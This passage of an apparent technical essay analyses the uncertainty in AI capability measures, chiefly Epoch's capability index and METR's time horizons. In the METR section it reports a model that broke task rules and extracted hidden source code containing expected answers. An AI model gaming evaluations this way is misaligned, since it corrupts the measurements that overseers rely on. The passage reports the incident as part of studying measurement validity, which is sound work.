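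### What Epoch's intervals include

The first version's error bars had no stated coverage. Ho and colleagues extended each model's bar to the point where changing that model's capability increased the overall misfit by 5%, but this threshold isn't tied to a probability. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) introduced a replacement with better-justified uncertainty estimates.

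The new version is Bayesian. It reports a mean and a 90% credible interval (5th to 95th percentile) for each model. Capabilities and difficulties have flat priors over a very wide range. Slopes and noise levels have hierarchical priors, which means that the statistical model estimates how much these parameters usually vary from all the benchmarks together. A new benchmark with few scores therefore gets a slope and a noise level near the typical ones.

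The intervals account for more than the sampling error of each score. Since σ_b comes from how widely scores scatter around the curve, it includes the effects of prompts, harnesses and judges, and of any skill that only benchmark b requires. Epoch's priors centre σ_b on about 0.10, close to the 9 points calculated earlier from Zhu's correlation between benchmarks. The intervals also include uncertainty about slopes and difficulties, because the fit estimates all parameters jointly.

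They leave out errors that a model's scores share. The likelihood assumes that a model's scores on different benchmarks are independent given its capability, so if a developer trains for benchmarks in general, the index counts the whole effect as capability. Epoch AI acknowledges that this can make the index overestimate some models. It also says there is some evidence that open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, are optimised more aggressively for benchmarks, so their gap to proprietary models may be larger than it looks. Developers may also report only flattering scores. To counter this, Epoch runs its own evaluations and collects scores from independent leaderboards, which publish results whether or not they are flattering.

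The intervals also don't allow for a different choice of benchmarks or a wrong curve shape. Ho and colleagues suspected one such bias. The newest benchmarks have few high scores, so most of their data lie on the flat part of the curve, and the fit probably overestimates their difficulty. A model that then does well on one of them would tend to get a capability estimate that is too high.

### Is one dimension enough?

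A single number per model fits the scores fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, Ho and colleagues' predictions accounted for an average of 81% of the variance (R² = 0.81). Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.90 between individual benchmarks and the ECI (range 0.46 to 0.96). These correlations overstate the agreement because the index includes each of those benchmarks. They also depend on which models the analyst includes, because both scores and capability rise with release date and training compute.

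The prediction errors follow a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its capability predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, a benchmark with images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for such patterns with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of scores that account for the most variance. The first component had positive weights on all the main benchmarks and captured about half the variance. The remaining components were judged by comparing their size with that of components found in random data of the same shape, and the second was borderline. It gave positive weight to tasks in which a model operates a computer or works as an agent, and negative weight to video, visual puzzles and very hard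 mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on this component were all versions of Claude, and the lowest was GPT-5.

The analysis filled in missing scores from the five most similar models, which probably makes the data look simpler than they are, but later results fit the same pattern. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) fits the index separately to coding and mathematics benchmarks, and finds that Claude models in most generations have scored higher on the coding index than on the general ECI. Their shortfall in mathematics may be closing, since it was within 1 point for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

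Epoch describes two situations that would produce almost the same scores. In one, a single underlying ability drives performance on everything. In the other, developers improve many unrelated abilities at once because customers want them all. A high ECI is good evidence about a task that no benchmark covers in the first situation, but weak evidence in the second. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on Epoch's own work tasks. None met the standard Epoch expects of employees, including the two with the highest ECI.

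A Bayesian refit of the index in 2026 estimated four skills for each model, labelled fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and performance on older question-answering tests. It also included groups of people as test-takers. Most people find abstract puzzles easy and graduate-level science hard, while many models show the reverse, and a single capability score can't account for both patterns. The four-skill version predicted scores left out of the fit much better than a one-skill version.

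But only 6% of its table had scores, and repeated runs of the fit found different sets of skills. To get one answer, its developers had to assume that experts are at least as good as generalists on every skill, and that each new release in a family tends to improve on the last. Identification was still weak, and four of the ten runs placed the human groups and 18 of the models differently. For recent models, positions on the fourth skill came almost entirely from those assumptions, because nobody had tested leading models on the older benchmarks that define it.

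### Kearns and model size

If one factor dominates, it may still not be a capability. Kearns studied 4,395 open models from the OpenLLM Leaderboard on 19 sets of reasoning problems from BIG-Bench Hard. An ordinary factor analysis of the raw scores found one factor that explained 72% of the variance the tasks shared. The number of parameters in the model (the values that training adjusts) accounted for 47% of the variation in that factor. Kearns concluded that the general factor was a proxy for size, and proposed a "structured capabilities model" in which size affects capabilities and capabilities affect scores:

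f_j = w log n_j + ε_j

log[(B_ij − c_i) / (1 − B_ij)] = L_i f_j + E_ij

Here n_j is the number of parameters in model j, f_j is the vector of its five capabilities, and ε_j is the part of f_j that size doesn't explain. B_ij is the model's score on task i, c_i is the score from guessing, L_i contains the factor loadings, and E_ij is measurement error. The equation leaves out a shift and a change of unit for each task. The left side of the second line turns an S-shaped curve with a guessing floor into a straight line.

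Kearns compared this with the same model without size:

| | Without size | With size |
|---|---|---|
| Comparative fit index (higher is better) | 0.984 | 0.978 |
| Root mean square error of approximation (lower is better) | 0.062 | 0.068 |
| Akaike information criterion (lower is better) | 222,038 | 218,743 |
| Bayesian information criterion (lower is better) | 222,703 | 219,439 |

The first two rows measure how closely each model reproduces the pattern in the data, and both models do well by the usual standards. The last two combine likelihood with a penalty for extra parameters, and they support including size.

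To test prediction, Kearns left out one task at a time, estimated capabilities from the other 18, and used the bottom 80% of scores on the left-out task to predict the top 20%. The mean squared error, in the transformed units, averaged 1.156 for the structured model, 1.473 for capabilities from principal components, and 3.561 for size alone. The difference between the first two was not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and 70% of it came from a single task.

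These results support a weaker conclusion than Kearns draws. Size explains less than half of the general factor's variation. After Kearns removed the effect of size from every task, the average correlation between tasks fell only from 0.64 to 0.48, so a large common component remained. Capabilities estimated from scores also predicted performance on new tasks far better than size did, which they could not do if they were only a proxy for size.

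Including size probably wasn't what broke up the dominant factor, either. The three largest factors explained 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance with size included, and 41%, 37% and 14% in the model with the same S-shaped curve but without size. Nearly all the difference came from the change from straight lines to a curve. A general factor found with straight lines may partly reflect scores flattening out near the floor and the ceiling, and the ECI already uses a curve.

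Many of the 4,395 models are variants of a few base models, so the sample is less informative than its size suggests. Kearns describes an earlier study in which Ilić and Gignac cut 3,862 models from the same source to 591 by removing redundant ones. They still found a general factor, and model size explained 25% of its variation.

### Errors shared across benchmarks

The second component that Epoch found is an error if the target is general capability, because it raises or lowers many of a model's scores together. The same applies to training on material that resembles benchmarks. (An error that affects all models equally does no such harm, because the fit treats it as a change in difficulty.)

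To see how much this matters, suppose that each benchmark alone would locate a model with a standard error of 4 points, which is what a slope of 0.1 and a noise level of 0.10 give at a score of 50%. Let the errors on any two benchmarks have a correlation of 0.2, and compare the 90% interval that assumes independence with the truth:

| Benchmarks | Reported 90% interval | Actual standard error | Actual coverage |
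|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | ±3.3 | 2.5 | 81% |
| 10 | ±2.1 | 2.1 | 67% |
| 40 | ±1.0 | 1.9 | 42% |

The reported interval keeps shrinking as the number of benchmarks grows, but the actual error never falls below 1.8 points. The AI models tested on the most benchmarks therefore have the least trustworthy intervals. The correlation of 0.2 is invented, and estimating the real one requires a statistical model with more than one dimension or a comparison between benchmarks from very different sources.

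Agreement between two indices doesn't rule out shared errors either. Epoch AI found that progress sped up in 2024 on both the ECI and METR's time horizons. But the essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that a common measurement artefact could explain both, because people build benchmarks in response to what models can do.

### Shrinkage and average coverage

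When estimates are noisy, the most extreme ones are usually too extreme. Shrinkage corrects this by pulling each estimate toward the average of all models. Suppose the true capabilities of a group of new models have a standard deviation of τ and each estimate has a standard error of s. The best weight on a model's own estimate is

w = τ² / (τ² + s²)

and the rest of the weight goes to the average. This w is the reliability ratio again. Empirical Bayes methods estimate τ and the average from the whole group of models, and then treat them as the prior.

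With τ = 3 and s = 3, the weight is 0.5. An ordinary 90% interval is ±4.9 points, and the empirical Bayes interval is ±3.5. If true capabilities are normally distributed, the empirical Bayes intervals contain the truth for 90% of the models on average. As with the Bayesian intervals in the first section, coverage varies by model. It is 98% for a model of average capability but 63% for one 6 points above average.

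Even the average can fall short if capabilities aren't normally distributed, for example if most models are nearly identical and a few are far ahead. The economists Timothy Armstrong, Michal Kolesár and Mikkel Plagborg-Møller developed robust empirical Bayes intervals for this case. They keep the shrunken estimate and widen the interval until average coverage is at least 90% for every distribution with the given variance. The results for s = 3 are:

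| True spread τ | Ordinary interval | Empirical Bayes interval | Its lowest average coverage | Robust interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | ±4.9 | ±3.5 | 89% | ±3.6 |
| 1 | ±4.9 | ±1.6 | 80% | ±2.3 |

Making the interval robust widens it almost not at all when the estimates are reasonably reliable. Robustness matters most when models are so close together that noise accounts for most of the differences between their scores. Even then, the robust interval guarantees coverage only on average across models. In the first row, its coverage is 66% for the model that is 6 points above average.

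The current ECI avoids this problem because its flat prior on capability does not pull models toward the average. Ho and colleagues' original fit penalized large parameter values, which has an effect similar to shrinkage. For a safety decision about one named model, the unshrunk interval is better because honest coverage has to hold for exceptional models too. Shrunken estimates are better for a developer or buyer making many decisions who cares about the typical error.

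### The model at the top

A flat prior also makes the top-ranked model's estimate too high on average, even if nobody behaves strategically. The best score among a developer's many variants is too high in the same way.

With ten models, τ = 3 and s = 3, the highest estimate is on average about 6.5 points above the group's mean, but that model's true capability is on average only 3.3 points above it. The ordinary 90% interval around the highest estimate contains the model's true capability about 75% of the time. Shrinkage would remove the bias if the true capabilities were normally distributed with spread τ.

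The wider intervals suggested earlier for a developer's variants don't require this assumption. With ten models and 90% coverage, they extend about 2.6 standard errors each way instead of 1.645, so the interval for the top model grows from ±4.9 to ±7.7 points. Isaiah Andrews, Toru Kitagawa and Adam McCloskey have developed shorter intervals for winners. These are close to the ordinary interval when the winner is far ahead.

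Often the question is only which model is best. Magne Mogstad and colleagues build confidence sets for ranks from pairwise differences:

1. Test every pair of models, with a threshold strict enough that the chance of any false difference is at most 10%.
2. For each model, count how many others are significantly better and how many are significantly worse.
3. Its best possible rank is one more than the first count, and its worst possible rank is the number of models minus the second.

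With five models there are ten pairs. If every difference has a standard error of 2 points, the threshold is about 5.2 points.

| Model | Estimated capability | Ranks in the confidence set |
|---|---|---|
| A | 174 | 1 to 3 |
| B | 172 | 1 to 3 |
| C | 170 | 1 to 4 |
| D | 166 | 3 to 4 |
| E | 159 | 5 |

All five sets contain the true ranks at least 90% of the time, whatever the models' true capabilities. A, B and C could each be the best, so the data don't support a headline that names A the most capable model. Epoch's Bayesian fit can provide the standard errors of the differences, but shared errors would make them too small, as they do for single models.

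### Anthropic's version in 2026

Anthropic computes its own version of the index, the AECI, from internal and public benchmarks. According to a summary called *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic introduced the measure in its evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, where the error bars were large because there weren't enough sufficiently hard benchmarks. Anthropic mainly wanted to see whether progress was speeding up. For Claude Opus 4.7, it fitted a line to eight earlier leading models and found the new model about 1 point above it, within the trend's error bars.

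The set of benchmarks changes between releases. *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* quotes Anthropic as saying that it based the estimate for Claude Opus 4.8 on 11 evaluations, compared with 25 for earlier launches. If the benchmarks are equally informative and their errors are independent, this makes the standard error about 50% larger. The older models' values also shifted slightly, so only numbers from the same fit can be safely compared.

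The AECI and the ECI can disagree by more than their intervals suggest. Claude Fable 5.2 has an AECI of 179.4, while a comment under Lifland (2026), *Seth Lifland's Shortform*, gives its ECI as 173. According to the same comment, Anthropic's system card lists a score of 177.1 for the closely related Claude Mythos 5.2. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, guesses that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agentic tasks and that mathematics has more influence on Epoch's at the high end. If so, the two indices measure somewhat different capabilities, and it is unsurprising that Anthropic's rates Claude models higher, given their strengths.

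In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer used the index in an argument about how to limit the pace of AI development. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded to a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that developers set common limits based partly on pretraining loss. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, with lower values indicating better prediction. Kaplan objects that this loss does not measure anything that reinforcement learning adds.

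The figures appear in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than its o3 (0.876 compared with 0.902) but also a lower AECI (137 compared with 149), so a limit based on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had practically the same loss, while their AECI rose from 130 to 140.5. The general factor in these scores therefore reflects more than the scale of pretraining. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add an index such as the ECI, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research.

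The post also gives values for three unreleased Claude models, which rise from 175.8 in August to 181.8 in September and 186.3 in November. The November model is 6.9 points above Fable 5.2. This gap is probably real, because a difference between two models has a standard error of about 2.7 points under the assumptions of the earlier table, with 25 benchmarks per model and a correlation of 0.2 between errors. The standard error may well be smaller, since models from one developer share many of their errors, which cancel in the difference. The comparison with OpenAI is much less certain, because GPT-6.2 Astra's AECI of 176.4 is only 3 points below Fable 5.2's, and Anthropic tested Claude models in their best internal configuration but OpenAI's models in the public one.

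## METR's time horizon: task difficulty measured by noisy human times

METR measures capability by how long tasks take a skilled person, a unit that is easier to understand than the ECI's points, which have no meaning outside the index. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which a fitted curve predicts a 50% chance of success. A four-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a skilled person four hours, not to how long the model works alone, since models usually finish much faster than people.

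METR's current task set, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take people from about a second to about 30 hours. METR pays professionals to attempt them and records the geometric mean of the successful times, an average on the log scale. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR had no usable timings for 29% of the tasks and relied on an expert's judgement instead. Recorded task length, the explanatory variable in METR's regression, is therefore also an error-prone indicator of difficulty.

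### A ratio of two coefficients

For each AI model, METR fits a logistic regression of success on the logarithm of human time:

log-odds of success = a − b log₂ t

Here t is the task's length in hours, a is the log-odds of success on a one-hour task, and b is how much the log-odds fall each time the length doubles. The chance of success is 50% where the log-odds are zero, so the horizon h satisfies:

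log₂ h = a / b

The 80% horizon comes from the same two coefficients, with a − 1.39 in place of a. METR puts the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 11 hours 59 minutes and its 80% horizon at about 1 hour 10 minutes, which implies a slope b of about 0.41. The fitted chance of success is then 91% on 15-minute tasks, 81% on one-hour tasks and 40% on 24-hour tasks. Because the curve is so flat, small errors in its height cause large errors in the horizon. Raising the curve from 50% to 60% at 12 hours, with the same slope, would double the horizon.

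METR gets its 95% intervals from a bootstrap in three layers, because tasks come in about 80 families of similar ones:

1. Draw task families at random, with replacement.
2. Draw tasks within each chosen family, and then attempts within each chosen task.
3. Refit the curve and record the horizon.
4. Repeat many times and keep the middle 95% of the horizons.

The interval thus shows how much the horizon might change with other tasks of the same kind. This is the generalized target from the first section, and it gives a wider interval than rerunning a fixed set of tasks would. METR's *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (January 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Thomas Kwa, who wrote it, had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

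Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than this, because models tend to succeed on the same tasks. But METR runs the bootstrap separately for each model, so the published intervals don't show how precise a comparison is. A bootstrap that drew the same tasks for both models in each round would show this.

### The error in human times

METR's intervals treat the recorded task lengths as exact. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026), METR measured the error in those lengths. It used tasks that several people had completed to measure the variation between attempts, and tasks with both an expert estimate and a timed success to measure the error in the estimates. About 80% of single attempts fall within a factor of three of the true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. On the natural log scale, the standard deviations are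 0.78 for single attempts and 1.05 for expert estimates. Averaging three successful attempts would reduce the 0.78 to 0.45, which puts 80% of the averages within a factor of about 1.8.

If this error is classical, it flattens the curve, as luck in one year's income flattened the consumption line. The flattened curve still has roughly the right height at the average task length, so the error in the horizon grows with distance from that length. Suppose the average task takes 30 minutes, a model's true horizon is 8 hours (four doublings above the average), and the reliability ratio of log task length is 0.9. If we treat the regression as linear, the fitted curve reaches 50% at 4 / 0.9 = 4.4 doublings, or 10.9 hours. Horizons well below 30 minutes would come out too short, so the noise exaggerates the differences between weak and strong models.

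An error that multiplies every task's human time by the same factor changes the horizons but not their rate of growth. If METR's contractors need twice as long as top engineers, for example, every horizon is twice as long as it would be in top engineers' time. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that carrying the uncertainty in human times through the analysis widened the horizons' intervals by only 14%, while a systematic error as large as the spread between people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The time in which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every variation. One untested possibility is that METR gave harder tasks to better people, which would make hard tasks look too short and could affect the doubling time.

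METR also leaves out failed attempts, reasoning that people often failed for irrelevant reasons. Counting a failure after six hours as evidence that the task takes longer than six hours would raise measured task lengths. ErnestScribbler estimates that including failures raises horizons by 28 to 47%.

### Simulation-extrapolation

To estimate what the horizon would be without noise in the human times, METR used simulation-extrapolation (SIMEX):

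1. Choose an extra amount of noise, λ times the variance that the recorded lengths already contain.
2. Create 200 copies of the data with random noise of that size added to the log task lengths. METR left its shortest tasks unchanged, because it had timed them in another way.
3. Refit the success curve to each copy and record the horizon.
4. Repeat for several values of λ, and fit the relation h(λ) = h(0) × e^(cλ), where c measures how fast the horizon grows with noise.
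5. Set λ = −1, which corresponds to removing all the original noise. The corrected horizon is h(0) × e^(−c).

For Claude Opus 4.6 the horizon falls from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 38 minutes, a reduction of 36%. METR repeated the exercise with other curves and with only its private tasks, whose text and solutions are not public:

| Success curve | Corrected horizon, all tasks | Corrected horizon, private tasks |
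|---|---|---|
| Logistic, own slope for each model | 7 h 38 min (−36%) | 5 h 20 min (−26%) |
| Logistic, one slope for all models | 7 h 51 min (−6%) | 5 h 36 min (−3%) |
| Weibull | 6 h 49 min (−39%) | 5 h 13 min (−30%) |

The percentages are changes from each curve's own uncorrected horizon. The curves agree better after the correction than before it, which is mildly reassuring about the choice of curve. But this agreement isn't evidence about the amount of noise, because every row assumes the same amount.

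METR doesn't put much trust in these figures. There are no data at negative values of λ, so the last step extends the trend to where nobody can check it. METR is also unsure of the size and form of the noise, which the method needs as inputs. And the trend averages very different results. Adding as much noise as the data already contain sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes raised it by 150%. Overall, METR guesses that the correction lowers leading models' horizons by about 30%, but it can't rule out anything from 0 to 60%. It didn't compute intervals for the corrected horizons.

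A simpler check caps every recorded task time at eight hours. This lowered recent models' horizons by 10 to 15%, so badly overestimated times for long tasks are not the main reason the horizons are long. For models before Opus 4.5, the SIMEX correction made little difference to the 50% horizon. Correcting for noise generally raises 80% horizons because it makes the curve steeper.

### Classical or Berkson error

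SIMEX assumes that recorded task lengths scatter around the true length. If true lengths instead scatter around the recorded length, the error is Berkson error, and the 50% horizon needs no correction. Some tasks recorded at 12 hours are then shorter and others longer, but the deviations are equally likely in both directions on the log scale, so the success rate still crosses 50% at the same length.

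The two cases look alike to SIMEX, because adding noise flattens the curve in both. Take the earlier example, with a true horizon of 8 hours, an average task of 30 minutes, and a noise variance equal to a ninth of the variance in log length (true length in the first row, recorded length in the second):

| Error in human times | Uncorrected horizon | Horizon after SIMEX |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | 10.9 h | 8.0 h |
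| Berkson | 8.0 h | 5.9 h |

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, makes this point about a related quantity. Zhao asks whether an AI agent becomes more likely to fail further into a task. The success curve alone is not enough to tell, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, so Zhao also uses the probability that two runs of a task both succeed. If the risk of failure per human minute were constant, two successes on a one-hour task would be as likely as one success on a two-hour task, and the curve for two successes would be the success curve shifted by one doubling of task length. A smaller shift suggests that the risk rises as the task goes on.

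Classical error inflates that shift by a factor of one over the reliability ratio, while Berkson error does not change it. Zhao applies SIMEX with METR's noise levels and finds that the median shift for the most capable models drops from 0.52 to 0.43. But in a simple example with Berkson error, SIMEX over-corrects by 5.5% when the noise is as large as in single timed attempts, and by 9.9% when it is as large as in expert estimates. A rising SIMEX curve is therefore not evidence that the error is classical.

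Human times probably contain both kinds of error. The error in timed attempts seems classical, since people working on the same task finish sooner or later than average. When an expert gives a best guess from a task's description, the error is closer to Berkson, because tasks with the same description can turn out long or short. An expert who misjudges each task at random adds classical error. For tasks with both an estimate and a timing, METR could look into this by regressing the log of the timed length on the log of the estimate. The slope should be about 1 under Berkson error and lower under classical error. However, those tasks are a selected group, because somebody finished each of them.

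Zhao's results depend on where the task times come from. Nine of the ten most capable models had 95% intervals for the shift entirely below one when all tasks were included, but none did when only tasks that people had timed were included. Measurement error could explain this, but so could the timed tasks being of a different type.

### When human time is a poor guide to difficulty

Even a perfectly measured human time is only a proxy for how hard a task is for an AI. METR's regression assumes that difficulty rises in a straight line with log time. Nguyen and Fithian estimate the relation instead, with an item response model of 26 AI models on the 228 tasks:

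log-odds of success = θ_j − b d_i

d_i = f(log₂ t_i) + family effect + task effect

Here θ_j is the capability of AI model j, d_i is the latent difficulty of task i, and f is a flexible curve that never decreases. The two random effects allow tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty. A model's horizon is the task length at which its success rate averages 50% over all tasks of that length.

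The estimated f rises almost steadily except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat, so tasks of 3 minutes and 25 minutes are about equally hard for AI models. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes therefore takes a much smaller gain in capability than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The children's test scores had the same problem, since equal steps on the scale need not be equal steps in skill. The shape of f is unknown for tasks of more than 30 hours, and it could flatten or steepen again.

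Nguyen and Fithian also allow for dependence among repeated runs. If runs were independent given a task's length, all of a model's runs on a task would have the same result in about 60% of cases, but they actually do in 83%. For example, METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeds on about a third, always fails on another third, and has mixed results on the rest. Extra runs of the same task therefore add little information. METR's bootstrap largely accounts for this because it resamples task families and tasks before attempts. A standard error that treated every run as independent would be much too small.

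To test their curves, Nguyen and Fithian repeatedly left out a fifth of the task families and predicted the results on them. Their two new models did better than the common-slope logistic regression on all 12 measures of accuracy, and that regression did better than METR's usual one on 11 of them. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, whose curves pass through the flat stretch. Some of these models' new horizons lie outside METR's original 95% intervals. For individual models, the evidence is mostly too weak to show which method is better. For the most capable models, all the fitted curves nearly coincide, so this work doesn't settle whether Opus 4.6's horizon is 12 hours or 8.

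Nguyen and Fithian rescaled their capability estimates θ_j linearly, without using f. The rescaled values accounted for 99.6% of the variance in METR's log horizons and matched METR's figures more closely than the new horizons did. METR's numbers may therefore work better as a capability scale than as literal task lengths.

### Several growth curves fit equally well

Fitting capability and its growth together exposes another kind of uncertainty. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, used a Bayesian item response model in which ability follows one of four curves over time. A straight line corresponds to exponential growth in the horizon, and the others were a quadratic, a power law and a curve that levels off. All four fitted the data about equally well, but their forecasts differ by years:

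| Growth curve for ability | Horizon reaches one month (95% interval) | Horizon reaches 125 years (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | March 2028 to May 2029 | June 2031 to October 2033 |
| Power law | May 2027 to January 2029 | December 2028 to January 2033 |
| Quadratic | March 2027 to October 2028 | July 2028 to March 2032 |

The curve that levels off almost never reaches either length. Each interval has a 95% chance of containing the date only if its growth curve is right. Kwa replied that data going back to 2019 would narrow the choice of curve, and expected a straight line or a slightly faster power law to fit best. Moss then added the older models and found much the same ranking of fits, along with a bend in the trend that no single smooth curve fit well.

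Moss also claimed that METR overstates 80% horizons by roughly a factor of ten. A model might succeed 80% of the time on a task of average difficulty for its length, but less often on a random task of that length, because very hard tasks lower the average success rate more than easy ones raise it. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR reported an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes, while Moss estimated 21 minutes for tasks of average difficulty and 0.8 minutes for random tasks.

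METR's staff agreed that random tasks are the right target but disputed the estimate. METR fits its curve to both easy and hard tasks of each length, so the curve already averages over them, and Moss withdrew the statement that METR's method describes the average-difficulty case. A METR statistician with a similar Bayesian model had found 80% horizons twice as long as METR's published ones, rather than a tenth as long.

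Much of the disagreement may come from the human times. Moss treats them as exact, so when an expert records a 10-hour task as 1 hour, the model treats it as an unusually hard one-hour task. The statistician had handled tasks with estimated times separately. Only error in the times needs correcting, but with one recorded time per task, the data can't show how much of the scatter is error and how much is real variation in difficulty. Moss expects that modeling this error would widen all the intervals, and that prior assumptions would largely determine the 80% horizons.

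### The end of the task suite

A test can locate a model only if the model fails some of it. Of the 228 tasks, 31 take eight hours or more, and METR (2026) has human timings for only five of those. Just five tasks take 16 hours or longer, as The Decoder reports. The published intervals show what happens as models approach this limit:

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Estimate divided by lower end | Upper end divided by estimate |
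|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 60 min | 32 to 106 min | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| o3 | 121 min | 74 to 201 min | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 214 min | 117 to 480 min | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 min | 170 to 729 min | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 h | 5.3 to 66 h | 2.3 | 5.5 |

The last row comes from Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, and the others from METR's January release, before METR corrected a fitting mistake that had raised recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The lower end of the interval stays at roughly half the estimate in every row, while the upper end moves further above it. Many tasks still show that Opus 4.6 can do work that takes humans at least several hours, but almost none show the limit of what it can do. METR's David Rein has insisted that the measurement is "extremely noisy", Understanding AI reports.

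Near the limit, the horizon depends heavily on the shape of the curve. When METR refitted the curve as if Opus 4.6 had succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, which it had not, the model's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there flatten the fit and move the 50% point to longer tasks. Without those failures the curve can be steeper, and no long tasks constrain it at the other end. The forum post *How to game the METR plot* (shash42, 2025) describes an earlier case. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on nearly 60% of tasks of one to two hours, yet its original horizon was 59 minutes because it solved none of the tasks of two to four hours.

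A few tasks can also change the estimate a lot. Excluding the public tasks lowers Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because it removes strong results on four machine-learning tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR found no sign of memorisation. Excluding the public tasks usually changes other models' horizons by 5 to 10%.

Adding long tasks reduces the uncertainty. When METR doubled the number of tasks of at least eight hours, the upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. But the revision also changed what the horizon measures. It raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, lowered that of one version of GPT-4 by 57%, and shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

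In May 2026, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this task suite. The next month, it found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol broke the rules of the tasks more often than any public model it had tested with its standard agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) found that the horizon depended heavily on how it detected and scored such runs. The resulting error is non-classical, because a model's tendency to cheat and its skill at hiding it may rise with its capability. In September, METR (2026) based its capability testing of Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, including a contest to train a small language model quickly.

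METR updated its time horizon chart in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds tasks that are more open-ended and tasks that would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing The Information, that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months. Faisal gives no interval for the work-week figure. Longer tasks let METR measure longer time horizons, but few people will spend weeks on a task just to time it, so the human times for the longest tasks will depend even more on estimates.

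### A more defensible interval

METR's bootstrap includes the choice of tasks and the variation between runs. It leaves out several other errors, some of which are as large as those it includes:

| Source of error | In METR's interval? | Effect on the 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of tasks | Yes | Often a factor of 2 either way |
| Variation between runs | Yes | Included with the choice of tasks |
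| Random error in human times | No | About −30% for leading models, possibly 0 to −60% |
| Shape of the success curve | No | Up to −35% for recent models |
| Leaving out failed human attempts | No | Including them adds 28 to 47% |
| Error common to all human times | No | A factor of 2.3 either way |
| Treatment of cheating | No | Large for GPT-5.6 Sol |

METR notes that reasonable alternative analyses mostly give estimates inside the published intervals. This is a weaker property than coverage, because an interval wide enough to contain both 12 hours and 7.6 hours can still miss the true value too often if it is centred on the wrong estimate.

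Since the log horizon is a ratio, a Fieller set is the natural alternative to the bootstrap. For Opus 4.6 it would change little. Suppose the errors in a and b are independent, with standard errors of 0.15 and 0.081. These values give a Fieller set of 5.3 to 66 hours, exactly the published interval, whereas the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors on the log scale gives 4 to 36 hours. The agreement with the bootstrap is no accident. A resampled ratio exceeds a candidate value r when the resampled a − rb is above zero, and a − rb is also what Fieller's method tests. The two methods part ways only if the slope could be zero, and here it is five standard errors away. (A model that solved nearly every task would be another matter.)

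The interval's upper end, 66 hours, is its weak point because it is more than 30 hours beyond the longest task and depends on the logistic curve holding where there are no data. A Fieller set depends just as much on this assumption. Reporting only a lower bound avoids the problem. With the same standard errors, the one-sided 95% lower bound for Opus 4.6 is about 5.9 hours.

A lower bound must still account for errors that make the horizon look too long. If the SIMEX correction is right and the true horizon is 7 hours 38 minutes, the method that gave the published lower end of 5.3 hours would put the lower end too high in about 16% of repeated evaluations instead of 2.5%, and the whole interval would have about 84% coverage. Zhao's simulations are the only direct check of coverage with this kind of bootstrap. The intervals contained the true value 88 to 95% of the time, but Zhao ran only 40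 simulations per setting, studied the shift between curves rather than the horizon, and included no error in the human times.

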